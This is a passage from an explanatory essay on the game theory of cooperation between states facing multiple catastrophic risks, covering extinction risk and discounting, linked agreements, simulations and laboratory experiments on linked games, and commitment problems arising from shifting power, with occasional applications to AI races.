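More risks make this worse. Suppose five states each control one such risk. Even if the other four all show restraint, the world survives their risks with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. A's own restraint is then worth about 26 to A, which is less than the 28 A gives up by restraining. All five states therefore defect and get about 3 each, although they would get about 31 each if they all showed restraint. Adding risks has turned a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, even though each risk is as easy to reduce as before.

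Health economists have studied the same effect in individuals. *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks* (Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin, 1999) argues that judging a vaccination or screening programme only by its effect on the target disease may greatly underestimate its benefit. People who are less likely to die of one disease have more reason to protect themselves against others. *Death, Tetanus and Aerobics* looks for evidence of this in data on vaccination programmes that protect newborns from tetanus.

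Dow, Philipson and colleagues, in *Health investment complementarities under competing risks*, explain that reducing one risk of death strengthens the incentive to reduce others because nobody can die twice. They add that people should not waste resources on remote causes of death and should try to even out the risks from different causes. Similarly, if the world has a 0.5 chance of surviving risk 1 and a 0.9 chance of surviving risk 2, raising the 0.5 by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the chance of surviving both, while raising the 0.9 by 0.1 adds only 0.05. Protections against different risks can still compete for a limited budget. *A Theory of Health Investment under Competing Mortality Risks* (2002) looks for the conditions under which people who invest more against one cause of death also invest more against others, and warns that the investments can become substitutes when those conditions fail.

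*You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2002) presents a model with several decision-makers. Two airlines each decide whether to screen bags for bombs, at a cost of c. Without screening, an airline has probability p of loading a bomb onto its own plane and probability q of passing one to the other airline. Losing a plane costs L. Screening protects an airline from bombs it would have loaded itself, but not from bombs in bags transferred from the other airline.

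Screening is worth pL to an airline if the other airline also screens, but only pL(1−q) if the other does not, because a transferred bomb might destroy the plane anyway. When c lies between these two values, there is one equilibrium in which both airlines screen and another in which neither does. Heal and Kunreuther point out that this is not a prisoner's dilemma.

One participant can sometimes change everyone's behaviour. In an example with three airlines and a loss of 1,000, screening would cost two small airlines 85 each but is worth only 71.25 to each of them if nobody else screens. The third airline is the source of most of the transferred danger. Once it starts screening, the value to the others rises to 90 and they screen too. Heal and Kunreuther prove that if some smallest group can lead everyone else to follow, it consists of those who impose the most risk on others. If the result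 carries over to states, diplomats should begin with the governments that run the most dangerous programmes.

Each bomb in this model destroys one plane, while a terminal catastrophe ends the future of every state. Heal and Kunreuther's version for computer networks is closer to such a catastrophe, because a virus that enters through one machine can damage all of them. If nobody else on a large network has protection, an owner has almost no reason to pay for protection.

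The effect is reversed for research. If one company's discovery may reach the others for free, each has less reason to look for it when the others are already looking. States might therefore be more careful with their own AI systems when others are careful, but spend less on methods of controlling AI when others are paying for the research.

### Extinction risk and patience

A terminal risk also weakens promises about other dangers, because a chance h of extinction per period lowers a state's discount factor from β, its value without that risk, to β(1−h). The earlier threshold of 0.5 for sustaining restraint then becomes

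**β ≥ 0.5/(1−h).**

At h = 10%, β must be at least 0.56. At h = 30%, β must be at least 0.71, and above h = 50% no amount of patience is enough. This calculation treats h as fixed, but in many AI races h depends on how fast the states choose to go.

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner ask whether extinction differs from ordinary death as a reason to discount the future. Let m be an individual's chance of dying in a period from ordinary causes, and M the chance that humanity becomes extinct. A selfish person cares only about being alive to consume, so both risks matter equally, and the discount factor is (1−m)(1−M). A person who cares about their family line can partly make up for m by having children, but this does not protect against extinction. If births exactly replace deaths and descendants count equally, the discount factor is 1−M.

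A government that looks beyond the lives of its present citizens can ignore much of the discounting that comes from their deaths, but not the discounting that comes from the risk of extinction. The model also depends on the risk people believe they face, which may differ from the real one. A government that becomes convinced that AI could end humanity may therefore become less willing to pay for slow emissions cuts, even if the true danger has not changed.

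The size of the effect depends on how impatient the government already was. Growiec and Prettner cite an average discount rate of about 33% a year in experiments on individuals, compared with around 5% in models of whole economies. At a 5% discount rate, a 1% annual risk of extinction lowers the value of a permanent yearly benefit by nearly 18%. At 33%, it lowers it by about 4%. Extinction risk therefore most disrupts the plans of patient governments, which are also the most likely to cooperate over the long term.

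Growiec and Prettner argue that a greater threat of extinction reduces the incentive to prevent it. In their account, the threat makes people more impatient, so they invest less in safety, which raises the risk and makes them more impatient still. They allow an exception when people believe a particular measure will lower the risk. They derive the discount factors formally but do not model the decision to invest, so their conclusion depends a good deal on how strong this exception is.

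A simple calculation suggests that the exception is large for some measures and small for others. Suppose a state gets the same payoff in every period for as long as humanity survives, and its discount factor is β = 0.95. It would give up at most 33% of that payoff to cut the extinction risk permanently from 10% to 5% per period, but at most 20% to cut it from 20% to 15%. The remaining danger makes the same improvement worth less, which fits the paradox. But to remove the risk entirely, the state would give up as much as 66% if the risk were 10% and 79% if it were 20%. A greater danger therefore reduces what a state would give up for a partial reduction in risk, but increases what it would give up to eliminate the risk.

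A greater danger may also fail to produce restraint for reasons other than impatience. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a race in which a catastrophe that would harm both racers equally doesn't affect when they choose to deploy, however patient they are.

### Which assumptions decide the direction

The flood risk and the drought risk each increase the incentive to prevent the other, because people survive both disasters and feel the combined loss. After a terminal catastrophe, nobody is left to benefit from having prevented other disasters. The patience result extends the logic of the joint-survival game over time, since a state gets the later benefits of restraint only if the world survives until then.

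A damaging catastrophe can also weaken the incentive to avert a terminal one, because it makes survival worth less. In the joint-survival game with risk 2 removed, A's restraint was worth 40 and required A to give up 28. If climate damage reduced the value of survival from 100 to 80, restraint would be worth 32, and A would still choose it. If the damage reduced that value to 60, restraint would be worth 24, and A would no longer choose it.

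| Risk that A could reduce | Other risk, which remains | Effect of the other risk on A's incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging | Damaging | Stronger, if η is above 1 |
| Damaging | Terminal | Weaker |
| Terminal | Damaging | Weaker, if it makes survival worth less |
| Terminal | Terminal | Weaker |

The condition on η comes from two opposing effects. The drought leaves less consumption for a flood to destroy, which makes flood protection less valuable, but it also makes each remaining unit of consumption matter more. At η = 1 these effects cancel, and society in the two-date example would pay 0.29 to avert the flood whether or not it expects a drought. At η = 0.5, the drought lowers the willingness to pay from 0.27 to 0.23. Martin and Pindyck report that research in finance and macroeconomics usually puts η between 2 and 5, so the drought should normally strengthen the case for flood protection.

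A state's incentive to reduce one risk also depends on who pays to reduce the other. When a single state pays for everything, spending on drought protection leaves it less money for flood protection. When B pays to avert the drought, A keeps its money but has less need to prevent the flood. If both risks are terminal, however, B's spending gives A more reason to prevent the flood, because A is more likely to survive to enjoy the benefit.

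These models don't combine easily. The value −1/C in the two-date example is always negative, so giving extinction a value of zero would make it better than survival at any level of consumption. A modeller who wants to include both kinds of catastrophe has to decide separately how bad extinction is. Martin and Pindyck include deaths by treating a pandemic that kills 3.5% of people as equivalent to a 17.5% loss of consumption, but some people always survive in their model. No published model seems to include both damaging and terminal catastrophes in a single game between rival states.

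### Risks that tend to strike together

In the joint-survival game, the two risks were independent. But a war could raise the chance of several disasters at once. The effect of such links also depends on whether the disasters are damaging or terminal.

Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, give an example in which one person has a 1/2 chance of dying and another has a 1/4 chance. If the risks are independent, both die with probability 1/8 and both survive with probability 3/8. If the deaths overlap as much as possible, these probabilities rise to 2/8 and 4/8. If they overlap as little as possible, the two people never both die, and both survive with probability 2/8. The expected number of deaths is 0.75 in all three cases.

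Bernard and colleagues proved that with two risks, if each person's chance of dying is held fixed, a higher correlation always makes it more likely that both people die. They call such a distribution of deaths more catastrophic. The chance that nobody dies also rises.

When damaging catastrophes tend to strike together, the greater chance of a double disaster matters most. Suppose the flood and the drought each have a 50% chance of striking, and consumption again has a value of −1/C. The expected value at the later date is −2.25 if the two disasters are independent and −2.5 if they always strike together. When catastrophes are terminal, a second one adds no further harm, so only the chance of escaping both matters. With two 50% risks, that chance is 25% if the risks are independent and 50% if the catastrophes always strike together.

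Correlation between the risks also changes the game. Here are A's payoffs in the joint-survival game under three assumptions about how the risks are related, both before and after the states act.

| Relation between the risks | Both restrain | A restrains alone | A defects alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together as far as possible | 62 | 22 | 50 | 50 |
| Independent | 53 | 17 | 45 | 25 |
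| Apart as far as possible | 52 | 12 | 40 | 0 |

When the two risks are as strongly correlated as possible, the chance of surviving both equals the smaller of the two separate chances, which is the weakest-effort rule from the previous section. If B defects, A's restraint achieves nothing, because risk 2 would destroy the world in every case where A had prevented risk 1 from doing so. A now needs to be at least 70% confident that B will show restraint, compared with 50% when the risks are independent. The correlation makes the world safer if neither state acts, but it also makes it harder for them to start cooperating.

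When the two risks overlap as little as possible, each threatens the world in circumstances where the other doesn't. Restraint then adds 40 to A's expected payoff whatever B does, so both states choose restraint.

Two risks can be related because one policy can reduce both. Martin and Pindyck suggest that measures against nuclear terrorism might also prevent bioterrorism, in which case a government should treat the two as a single catastrophe with a combined rate of arrival. Other policies reduce one risk but add another, as cooling the planet with reflective particles might.

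With more than two risks, the chance of survival depends on more than how each pair is related. Bernard and colleagues describe three risks that each have a 50% chance of striking. Every pair is uncorrelated, yet either exactly two strike or none does. If each risk would end humanity by itself, the chance of survival would be 25%, compared with 12.5% if the three were fully independent. If instead either exactly one struck or all three did, every pair could still be uncorrelated, but the chance of survival would be zero.

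## Linking agreements on different risks

Issue linkage gives states another way to punish defection. If A and B have one agreement on emissions and another on reporting disease outbreaks, A can respond to B's breach of the first by suspending the second.

Economists first studied threats of this kind among companies. Two firms that compete in several markets might keep prices high in all of them because a price cut in one would start a price war everywhere. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) examines how competing in several markets affects the cooperation that firms can sustain. For firms, this cooperation means price-fixing, which is bad for the public, but the same mathematics applies to states that cooperate for better reasons.

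### Pooling the conditions

In the emissions game from the first section, T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, so restraint requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.5. Suppose that outbreak reporting has T = 4, R = 3 and P = 0. A government that hides an outbreak avoids travel bans for a while but loses a lot if reporting breaks down. Honest reporting then requires a δ of at least (4−3)/(4−0), or 0.25.

With δ = 0.4 and separate agreements, A reports outbreaks but doesn't cut emissions. Honest reporting is worth 5 to A, and hiding outbreaks is worth 4. Cutting emissions is also worth 5, but cheating is worth about 5.7.

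Now suppose both states follow a linked version of Grim, in which any breach ends cooperation on both issues forever. A state that cheats on one issue will lose both agreements anyway, so if it cheats at all, it does best to cheat on both at once. A keeps its promises if

ΣR/(1−δ) ≥ ΣT + δΣP/(1−δ),

where Σ means the sum over the issues. The same steps as for a single issue give

**δ ≥ Σ(T−R)/Σ(T−P).**

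Here the threshold is (2 + 1)/(4 + 4), or 0.375. At δ = 0.4, keeping both promises is worth 10 and breaking both is worth about 9.7, so A now cuts emissions too. The reporting agreement deters cheating with 1 unit to spare, which more than covers the shortfall of about 0.7 on emissions. Economists call this spare deterrence "slack".

The pooled threshold is an average of the separate thresholds, weighted by T−P on each issue, so it lies between the lowest and the highest. An issue with a low threshold and low stakes therefore lowers the average only slightly. If every payoff from outbreak reporting were a tenth as large, its separate threshold would still be 0.25, but the pooled threshold would be 0.48, so the link would no longer sustain the emissions agreement at δ = 0.4.

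| Discount factor | Agreements that hold if separate | Agreements that hold if linked |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Neither | Neither |
| 0.25 to 0.375 | Reporting only | Neither |
| 0.375 to 0.5 | Reporting only | Both |
| 0.5 or more | Both | Both |

In the second row, linking the issues destroys an agreement that would have survived on its own. Montez, Laferrière and colleagues (2021) warn in *Multigame contact and cooperation* that a casual reader of the theory might miss this. Players who know they are in that range should keep the issues separate.

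Issues can also differ in how often the parties deal with each other. *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas 1998) gives an example in which two firms can sustain high prices in one market if their discount factor, δ, is at least 0.5. In a second market the discount factor per period is δ², as if the firms met half as often, so δ must be at least 0.707. Linking the markets adds the two conditions together, giving δ + δ² ≥ 1, which holds once δ reaches 0.618. By the same logic, an agreement that inspectors can check every year could support one they can check only every two years.

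If the issues are identical, pooling them doubles both the numerator and the denominator of the threshold, leaving it unchanged. Spagnolo (1999) recounts in *Essays on Managerial Incentives and Product-Market Competition* that Bernheim and Whinston began with this "irrelevance result". Spagnolo then studied strictly concave objectives, where each extra unit of payoff is worth less than the one before. With such objectives, linkage can help even when the issues are identical.

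Suppose A and B play two copies of the emissions game, and each state's utility in a period is the square root of its total payoff. With separate agreements, δ must be at least 0.46, or A will cheat on one while the other continues. With a linked threat, 0.41 is enough, because if A cheats on both agreements, the second gain adds less to its utility than the first, and losing the second agreement reduces its utility more than losing the first.

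*Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* applies similar reasoning to governments. When issues are separable, linkage only moves spare deterrence from one issue to another. When they are substitutes, meaning that success on one makes success on the other less valuable, linkage also increases total deterrence. When they are complements, linkage reduces total deterrence.

In the previous section, protections against the flood and the drought were substitutes, while protections against two terminal catastrophes were complements. Linking agreements should therefore add the most deterrence when the risks are damaging rather than terminal.

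The pooled formula also applies only if every issue is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A and B link the emissions game to the stag hunt from the second section, where each gets 4 from mutual restraint, 3 from defecting alone and 2 from mutual defection. A state that cheats would break only the emissions agreement, because it has nothing to gain from defecting in the stag hunt while its partner restrains itself. It would get 5 + 4 once and 1 + 2 in every later period, so the threshold is (9−7)/(9−3), or 0.33. But carrying out the threat would end the stag-hunt cooperation, which both states want for its own sake, so both would have a reason to forgive the breach.

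### Exchanging concessions

In the examples so far, linkage made both states restrain themselves on both issues. It can also let each state give way where it loses little and its partner gains a lot. Folmer and von Mouche (2007) studied such exchanges in *Linking of Repeated Games*, using a framework of interconnected games that they and a colleague had introduced in 1993.

In a direct sum game, each state chooses an action on every issue at the same time and adds up its payoffs. With two states, two issues and two choices on each issue, each state has four possible combinations of actions, and the game has 16 outcomes. Repeating this game produces a tensor game, in which a state's action on one issue can depend on what happened earlier on any issue. The repetition is essential because, if the states play only once, the Nash equilibria of the combined game are just combinations of the equilibria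 of the separate games.

One of Folmer and von Mouche's examples combines two prisoner's dilemmas that are mirror images of each other. A's payoff comes first.

| | Both restrain | Only A restrains | Only B restrains | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 2, 1 | −3, 2 | 5, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Issue 2 | 1, 2 | −1, 5 | 2, −3 | 0, 0 |

If the states treat the issues separately and both restrain on each, A gets 2 + 1 and B gets 1 + 2, so each has a total of 3. On issue 1, however, their combined payoff is highest when only B restrains. B could achieve most of the risk reduction there with little effort, as a country might if its factories lay upstream of its neighbour's cities. But B would get −1 from restraining alone, and it can always get at least 0 by defecting, so no threat limited to issue 1 will make B accept this arrangement permanently.

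With the issues linked, B can restrain alone on issue 1 while A restrains alone on issue 2. A gets 5 − 1 and B gets −1 + 5, for a total of 4 each. Separate agreements can't match this. If B restrained alone on issue 1 just under half the time, and both states restrained in the other periods, B would still do slightly better than under mutual defection. A similar arrangement on issue 2 would bring each state's average total close to 3.5, but no higher.

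The exchange also requires less patience. If B responds to cheating by ending all cooperation, A gets 5 instead of 4 in the period when it stops restraining itself on issue 2, and 0 in every later period. The exchange therefore requires a discount factor of at least (5−4)/(5−0), or 0.2. Mutual restraint on issue 1 alone would require at least 0.6, because A could gain 3 by cheating.

Such an exchange also appeals to rivals because neither gets ahead. On issue 1 alone, B's concession would put A ahead by 6, which B would find hard to accept if it worried about relative gains. Folmer and von Mouche cite a real example of linkage, the deal between the European Union and Russia that covered membership of the World Trade Organization and participation in the Kyoto Protocol.

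Their theorems show when linking issues enlarges the set of average payoffs that very patient states can sustain. Linkage adds nothing if the issues are identical, or if all the payoffs on one are the same multiple of those on the other. It also adds nothing if no outcome on any issue would leave a state below its floor, the payoff it can guarantee itself, because a state could then be induced to make any concession without help from another issue.

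Linkage always enlarges the set if three conditions hold. First, the issues have exactly compensating asymmetries, as the mirrored pair does. Second, each separate game has a Nash equilibrium. Third, the outcomes with the highest combined payoff leave some state below its floor, as in the mirrored pair, where B gets −1 on issue 1 and A gets −1 on issue 2.

Folmer and von Mouche also state a corollary that covers prisoner's dilemmas more generally, but it seems too broad. An ordinary symmetric prisoner's dilemma is its own mirror image, and by their theorem, linking identical games adds nothing.

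They leave open how far the asymmetries can depart from an exact match before the guarantee fails, which matters because real issues never mirror each other perfectly. Their other examples show that linkage can help even when the issues don't mirror each other. They also show that linkage can enlarge the set of sustainable outcomes without adding any that both states prefer to the best outcomes they could already sustain.

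### Linked treaties with many members

Many global agreements are open to dozens of states, any of which may be tempted to free ride. Economists have proposed linking these agreements to benefits that members can withhold from outsiders, such as open trade or shared research. For example, a state that declined to cut emissions would lose access to the research.

Carraro and Marchiori (2003), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, asked whether states would choose to link two treaties. In their model, identical states first vote on linkage, which requires unanimity. Each state then decides what to sign, and finally the states set their policies, with the members of a treaty acting together. Carraro and Marchiori look for stable coalitions, which no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

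If linkage attracts more states to the climate treaty, the linked treaty has more signatories than a climate treaty alone would have, but no more than a research treaty alone would have. Some states that would have joined a separate research treaty may stay out of the linked one because they don't want to cut emissions. Linkage can therefore strengthen cooperation on climate while weakening it on research.

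Suppose three of ten states would sign a separate climate treaty, all ten would sign a separate research treaty, and seven would sign a linked one. A state outside the separate climate treaty gets a climate benefit of 6 from its members' cuts. In the linked treaty, it would get 9 after subtracting the cost of its own cuts, a gain of 3. But linkage also reduces the number of states cooperating on research from ten to seven. The state votes for linkage if this lowers each member's research benefit from 8 to 6, and against it if the benefit falls to 4, because the loss would then exceed the climate gain.

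In symbols, let P be a member's payoff and Q an outsider's, with a for the climate treaty and t for the research treaty. When all n states would sign a separate research treaty, and outsiders to the linked treaty do better than its members, states choose linkage if

**P_a(linked) − Q_a(separate) > P_t(n) − P_t(linked).**

The left side is what a free rider on the climate treaty gains by joining the larger group. The right side is what a member of the research treaty loses when that group shrinks.

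Carraro and Marchiori assume that a state supports linkage only if its worst possible result with linkage is better than its best possible result without it. This assumption and the unanimity rule both make the condition for linkage harder to meet, and majority voting would relax it. The condition is also harder to meet if outsiders share the benefits of research, because some states would then prefer to free ride on both treaties.

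Currarini and Marchiori (2022), in *Issue linkage*, found that linking independent issues does not necessarily raise welfare, even if more states cooperate. According to Barrett and Dannenberg (2022), in *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements*, if each state decides separately whether to make trade depend on contributions to a global public good, states at best face a coordination game and can't rely on reaching its better equilibrium.

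### How linkage can do harm

Negotiating two issues together is harder than negotiating one. Carraro and Marchiori note that writers on linkage emphasised this difficulty in the 1970s and 1980s. In their own model, the climate gains must also outweigh it. Linkage can serve purposes other than enforcement. *To Link or Not to Link?*, a study of climate negotiations, treats adding and removing issues as ways for states to shift a bargain in their own favour.

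A state may also leave an agreement because its circumstances change. *Issue linkage versus Ringfencing in Trade Agreements* (Long, Richardson and Stähler, 2019) models agreements whose future value is uncertain and which any country can leave at will. It compares linking agreements with ringfencing them, which means keeping them separate so that a country can leave one and stay in another. Ringfencing is better if the uncertainty is large enough.

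Linking two agreements can protect the weaker one from small shocks, but a large enough shock can end both. Suppose staying in an agreement on outbreak reporting is always worth 2 more to state A than leaving it, while the value of an emissions agreement can change. If a recession makes staying in the emissions agreement worth 1 less than leaving, A will leave it if the agreements are separate. If they are linked, staying in both is still worth 1 more than leaving both, so A stays. But if a severe recession makes staying in the emissions agreement worth 5 less than leaving, A will leave both and stop reporting outbreaks too.

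States can also mistake bad luck for cheating. If emissions rise in state B, state A may not know whether B broke its promise or just had a cold winter. Thomas gives an example in which two firms cooperate in two markets. Each market has a one-quarter chance of a fall in demand that looks like cheating, and any suspected cheating ends cooperation for good.

| Where cooperation survives | Separate markets | Linked markets |
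|---|---|---|
| Both markets | 9/16 | 9/16 |
| One market | 6/16 | 0 |
| Neither market | 1/16 | 7/16 |

Linking lowers the expected number of markets in which cooperation survives from 1.5 to about 1.1. The danger grows with the number of linked issues. With five issues and the same one-quarter chance of a false alarm on each, there would be about a 76% chance that all five agreements collapse.

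Better strategies can reduce this problem. In Thomas's full model, linkage can raise profits if firms respond more mildly to trouble in one market and more harshly to trouble in both at once. This works only if there is enough noise. When false alarms are rare, a firm can cheat in one market and expect the other to look normal, so it seldom faces the harsh punishment. Thomas also found that linking a market with perfect information to one with imperfect information may not raise profits, even if the first has slack. If this applies to treaties, a well-monitored agreement may help a poorly monitored one less than the pooled condition suggests.

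### Linked games in simulations

Even if linkage makes cooperation possible, players have to learn to use it. In *Evolving cooperation in multichannel games*, Donahue, Hauser and colleagues (2020) simulated a population of 50 players who repeatedly played two games with each other, an arrangement they called a multichannel game. In both games a player could give up 1 unit of payoff to help its partner, who received 5 in the high-benefit game and 3 in the low-benefit one. Players sometimes tried new strategies at random, and otherwise tended to imitate those who were doing well.

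When players could respond only within the same game, they cooperated 74.1% of the time in the high-benefit game and 37.5% in the low-benefit one. When they could link the games, these rates rose to 87.2% and 64.4%. Most cooperative players learned a strategy that Donahue and colleagues call Linked Tit-for-Tat, becoming less likely to cooperate in both games if a partner defected in one.

The simulations also suggest why linkage helps. Without it, a player who wants to deter cheating can forgive a defection at most 80% of the time in the high-benefit game and 67% in the low-benefit one. With linkage, only a weighted average of the two rates has to stay below a limit. A player could respond to a defection in the low-benefit game by always cooperating there, if it cut its cooperation in the high-benefit game to 80% in the next round. Players therefore have many more ways to sustain cooperation,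 and cooperation lasts longer. Displacing a fully cooperative strategy took an average of more than 18,000 randomly generated strategies when the games were linked and about 1,000 when they were not.

These players all met each other in both games. Basak and Sengupta (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in multichannel games on multiplex networks*, simulated players who might have different partners in each game. Linkage raised cooperation only if the two sets of partners overlapped substantially and players rarely misremembered what others had done. Large powers probably have enough overlap, since they deal with each other on almost every issue.

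### Linked games with human players

People in laboratory experiments have not done as well as the simulated players. The clearest test is *Multigame Contact* (Laferrière, Montez and colleagues, 2024), from the same team as the 2021 paper. Each participant played two prisoner's dilemmas at the same time, either both with the same partner or each with a different one. In both games, each player earned 135 points if both cooperated and 60 if both defected. A player who defected while the partner cooperated earned 144 points in the easy game and 216 in the hard one.

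The threshold was therefore 9/84, or 0.11, for the easy game and 81/156, or 0.52, for the hard game. The pooled threshold was 90/240, or 0.38. The experiment had 436 participants. After three guaranteed rounds, the chance of another round was 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, depending on the group, and this chance again served as the discount factor. When that chance was 0.5, restraint in the hard game was theoretically possible only between people who played both games with the same partner.

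Having the same partner changed the pattern of outcomes but made no significant difference to the rate of cooperation in either game at any of the three discount factors. The table shows the results at a discount factor of 0.5 and those of a second experiment, in which 128 new participants saw the result of the hard game before choosing in the easy one.

| Mutual restraint in | Same partner | Different partners | Same partner, hard game first | Different partners, hard game first |
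|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both games | 24% | 14% | 41% | 23% |
| Easy game only | 17% | 26% | 7% | 29% |
| Hard game only | 1% | 7% | 3% | 8% |
| Neither game | 58% | 53% | 49% | 40% |

Pairs who shared both games were more likely to cooperate fully, but also more likely not to cooperate at all. The second experiment was a more favorable test of the theory, because a player who cheated in the hard game could be punished immediately in the easy game. This lowered the pooled threshold to 0.06. People with the same partner in both games now cooperated significantly more in the hard game than people with different partners. Overall, however, they cooperated 60% of the time, compared with 57% for the others, and this difference was not significant.

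Participants clearly linked the games. In the *Online Appendix to "Multigame Contact"*, Laferrière, Montez and colleagues looked at people in the second experiment who had achieved mutual restraint in the hard game and had also cooperated in the easy one. Among those who played both games with the same partner, 94% cooperated again in the hard game if that partner had cooperated in the easy game, but only about half did if the partner had defected in it. Among those who played the games with different partners, the figures were 82% and 74%.

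Whether an all-or-nothing pattern is bad depends on the risks at stake. Suppose each game stood for a terminal risk from the previous section, which the world has a 0.9 chance of surviving if both states restrain themselves and a 0.5 chance otherwise. The outcomes at a discount factor of 0.5 would then imply a 42% chance of surviving both risks if the partner is the same in both games, and 39% if the partners are different. If the games stood for the flood and the drought, expected welfare at the later date would be −2.92 in either case. Partial success is worth less against terminal risks, so losing it matters less. But the participants were playing for the sum of two payoffs, and might have behaved differently if failure in one game had made success in the other worthless.

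Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe (2025), in *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games*, made a comparison missing from the earlier experiments. They had 316 students in the United Kingdom play one game, two games with the same partner, or two games with different partners. A player could give up 2 points so that the other player received 4 in the high-benefit game or 3 in the low-benefit one. The games lasted at least 20 rounds.

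| Cooperation rate | One game only | Two games, same partner | Two games, different partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-benefit game | 78.6% | 60.5% | 62.4% |
| Low-benefit game | 70.3% | 54.0% | 52.2% |

People cooperated less when they played two games, whoever their partners were. This result counted against the 2020 simulations, which Hauser and Hilbe had also worked on and which predicted that linkage would increase cooperation. People still linked the games, as in the other experiments. With the same partner, they cooperated in the high-benefit game about 90% of the time after the partner had cooperated in both games, and 65% after the partner had cooperated only in that one.

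The gap in cooperation between one game and two was already present in the first round, before anybody had broken a promise or punished a breach, so retaliation can't explain that initial gap. Playing two games at once may itself make people less cooperative, perhaps because it demands more attention.

A later experiment was closer to the mix of games that states face. In *Interplay of Cooperation and Coordination in Indefinitely Repeated Games* (Laferrière, Montez and colleagues, 2025), participants played a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt in each round. In theory, playing both with the same partner can strengthen cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma without endangering it in the stag hunt. In the experiment, it lowered payoffs and could reduce cooperation in both games. Many participants punished a defection only in the game where it happened, so the threat to cooperation in the other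 game did little to deter cheating. Others punished across games often enough to damage cooperation in both.

### Why the prediction failed, and what it means for states

Meeting the pooled condition makes restraint on both issues possible but, as in single games, does not guarantee it. In the simultaneous version of the 2024 experiment, the discount factor of 0.5 was also just below the hard game's own threshold of 0.52. Since people respond gradually to the discount factor, a large difference between the groups was not very likely. But this can't explain the result of the second experiment, where linkage lowered the threshold from 0.52 to 0.06 and overall cooperation barely changed.

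The larger problem was the losses from punishing defection. A linked threat causes little loss if it works, because nobody has to carry it out, but the participants defected fairly often and so suffered the punishment repeatedly. They could have gone back to treating the games separately and preserved cooperation in the easy one, but many didn't. Montez and colleagues describe this as a conundrum.

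Rossetti and colleagues tested some possible explanations in simulations. Players with the same partner in both games cooperated less if they updated their strategy in one game without considering its effect on the other, known as narrow bracketing. Strong spillovers, in which a player's choice in one game carries over to the other out of habit, could also reduce cooperation. Confusing what had happened in the two games increased cooperation, because players then had more reason to insist on cooperation in both.

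Linkage could work better between governments than it did between the students in the 2024 experiment. The students were anonymous and could not talk to each other, so nobody could explain that a defection in one game was about to end cooperation in the other. Diplomats can agree in advance which breaches will affect which agreements, and for how long. They also keep records and have months to decide, whereas the students had to make two choices a round for an hour or two.

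Other differences make linkage riskier for states. The students always learned exactly what their partners had done, while governments often have to guess, and Thomas's false alarms would add to the breakdowns seen in the laboratory. Students who ruined one match also started again with a new partner a few minutes later, which two great powers can't do if they let a dispute over emissions end their cooperation on disease or AI.

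Narrow bracketing could be as common in governments as in individuals, because different ministries usually handle different issues. Donahue and colleagues suggest that two companies might treat their markets as unlinked if independent subunits manage them. An environment ministry that negotiates emissions cuts may have no authority to suspend an agreement on outbreak reporting, and the health ministry may refuse. If B knows this, the pooled condition does not apply, no matter how much slack the reporting agreement has.

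## Why states cannot always commit to restraint

The threat of losing an agreement, or several linked ones, deters a state from cheating only if its partners could still hurt it afterwards. A state that gains a decisive lead by cheating may be beyond punishment. Its partners can foresee this and may refuse to make a deal. In a commitment problem like this one, all sides would gain from a deal, but at least one would later gain by breaking it, so the others do not believe its promise.

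### Shifting power

The standard account comes from research on war. Fighting destroys things both sides value, so there is always some peaceful settlement both would prefer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why governments that understand this still fight. One answer is that they have reasons to hide or exaggerate their strength. The other is the commitment problem, which can cause war even when each side knows exactly what the other wants.

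If state A is weak now but will soon be strong, it can promise B generous terms forever. Once A is strong, however, it will do better by demanding more, and there is no world government to stop it. B may therefore attack while it still has the advantage. In Fearon's account, B attacks because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, rather than a later attack by A.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that large, rapid shifts in power explain several kinds of war, and calculated how large the shift must be. To apply his reasoning, suppose states A and B divide a benefit of 1 per period with a discount factor of 0.9, so the benefits from all periods are worth 10 today. War would destroy a tenth of this total and give the winner the remaining 9. A's chance of winning is 0.3 today but will be 0.8 from the next period on.

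- If B attacks now, it expects 0.7 × 9 = 6.3.
- If B waits, it can keep at most the whole benefit of 1 this period. From the next period A could get 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 by fighting, so it will not accept less, and B is left with at most 2.8. B's total is at most 1 + 0.9 × 2.8 = 3.52.

B attacks, although both states would do better with a permanent split of 0.3 to A and 0.7 to B, which would be worth 3 and 7, compared with 2.7 and 6.3 from war. B cannot trust A to keep to that split once A is stronger. But if A's chance of winning rose by only 0.05 per period until it reached 0.8, B could get about 7 by gradually conceding more to A, and would not attack.

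*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that war is a significant risk shortly before one state develops such a system.

### When cheating brings a lasting lead

Repeated play does not always solve the problem. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back but prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Neither can deter the other by threatening to retaliate, because he could not carry out the threat once dead.

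A technological lead may be less final than that, but it can still weaken deterrence. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma from the first section has R = 3, T = 5, P = 1 and a discount factor δ of 0.8. A state that cheats now also has a probability q of winning permanent dominance, worth 6 in every later period. Otherwise, both states defect forever.

Keeping the promise is worth 3/(1−0.8) = 15. Cheating brings 5 at once, followed by a future worth 30 with probability q and 5 with probability 1−q. Its total value is

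**5 + 0.8 × [30q + 5(1−q)] = 9 + 20q.**

A promise of restraint holds only if 15 ≥ 9 + 20q, where q is the chance of dominance, so q must not exceed 0.3. With no chance of dominance, the promise would hold easily, because 15 is well above 9.

More patience raises the limit on q, but never above 0.4. When q is higher than that, a state that cheats expects to average more than 3 per period afterwards, so caring more about the future makes cheating more attractive. An agreement also requires q to be within the limit for both states. If q is 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B, A has good reason not to sign because B would cheat, even though A would have kept its own promise.

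### The security dilemma

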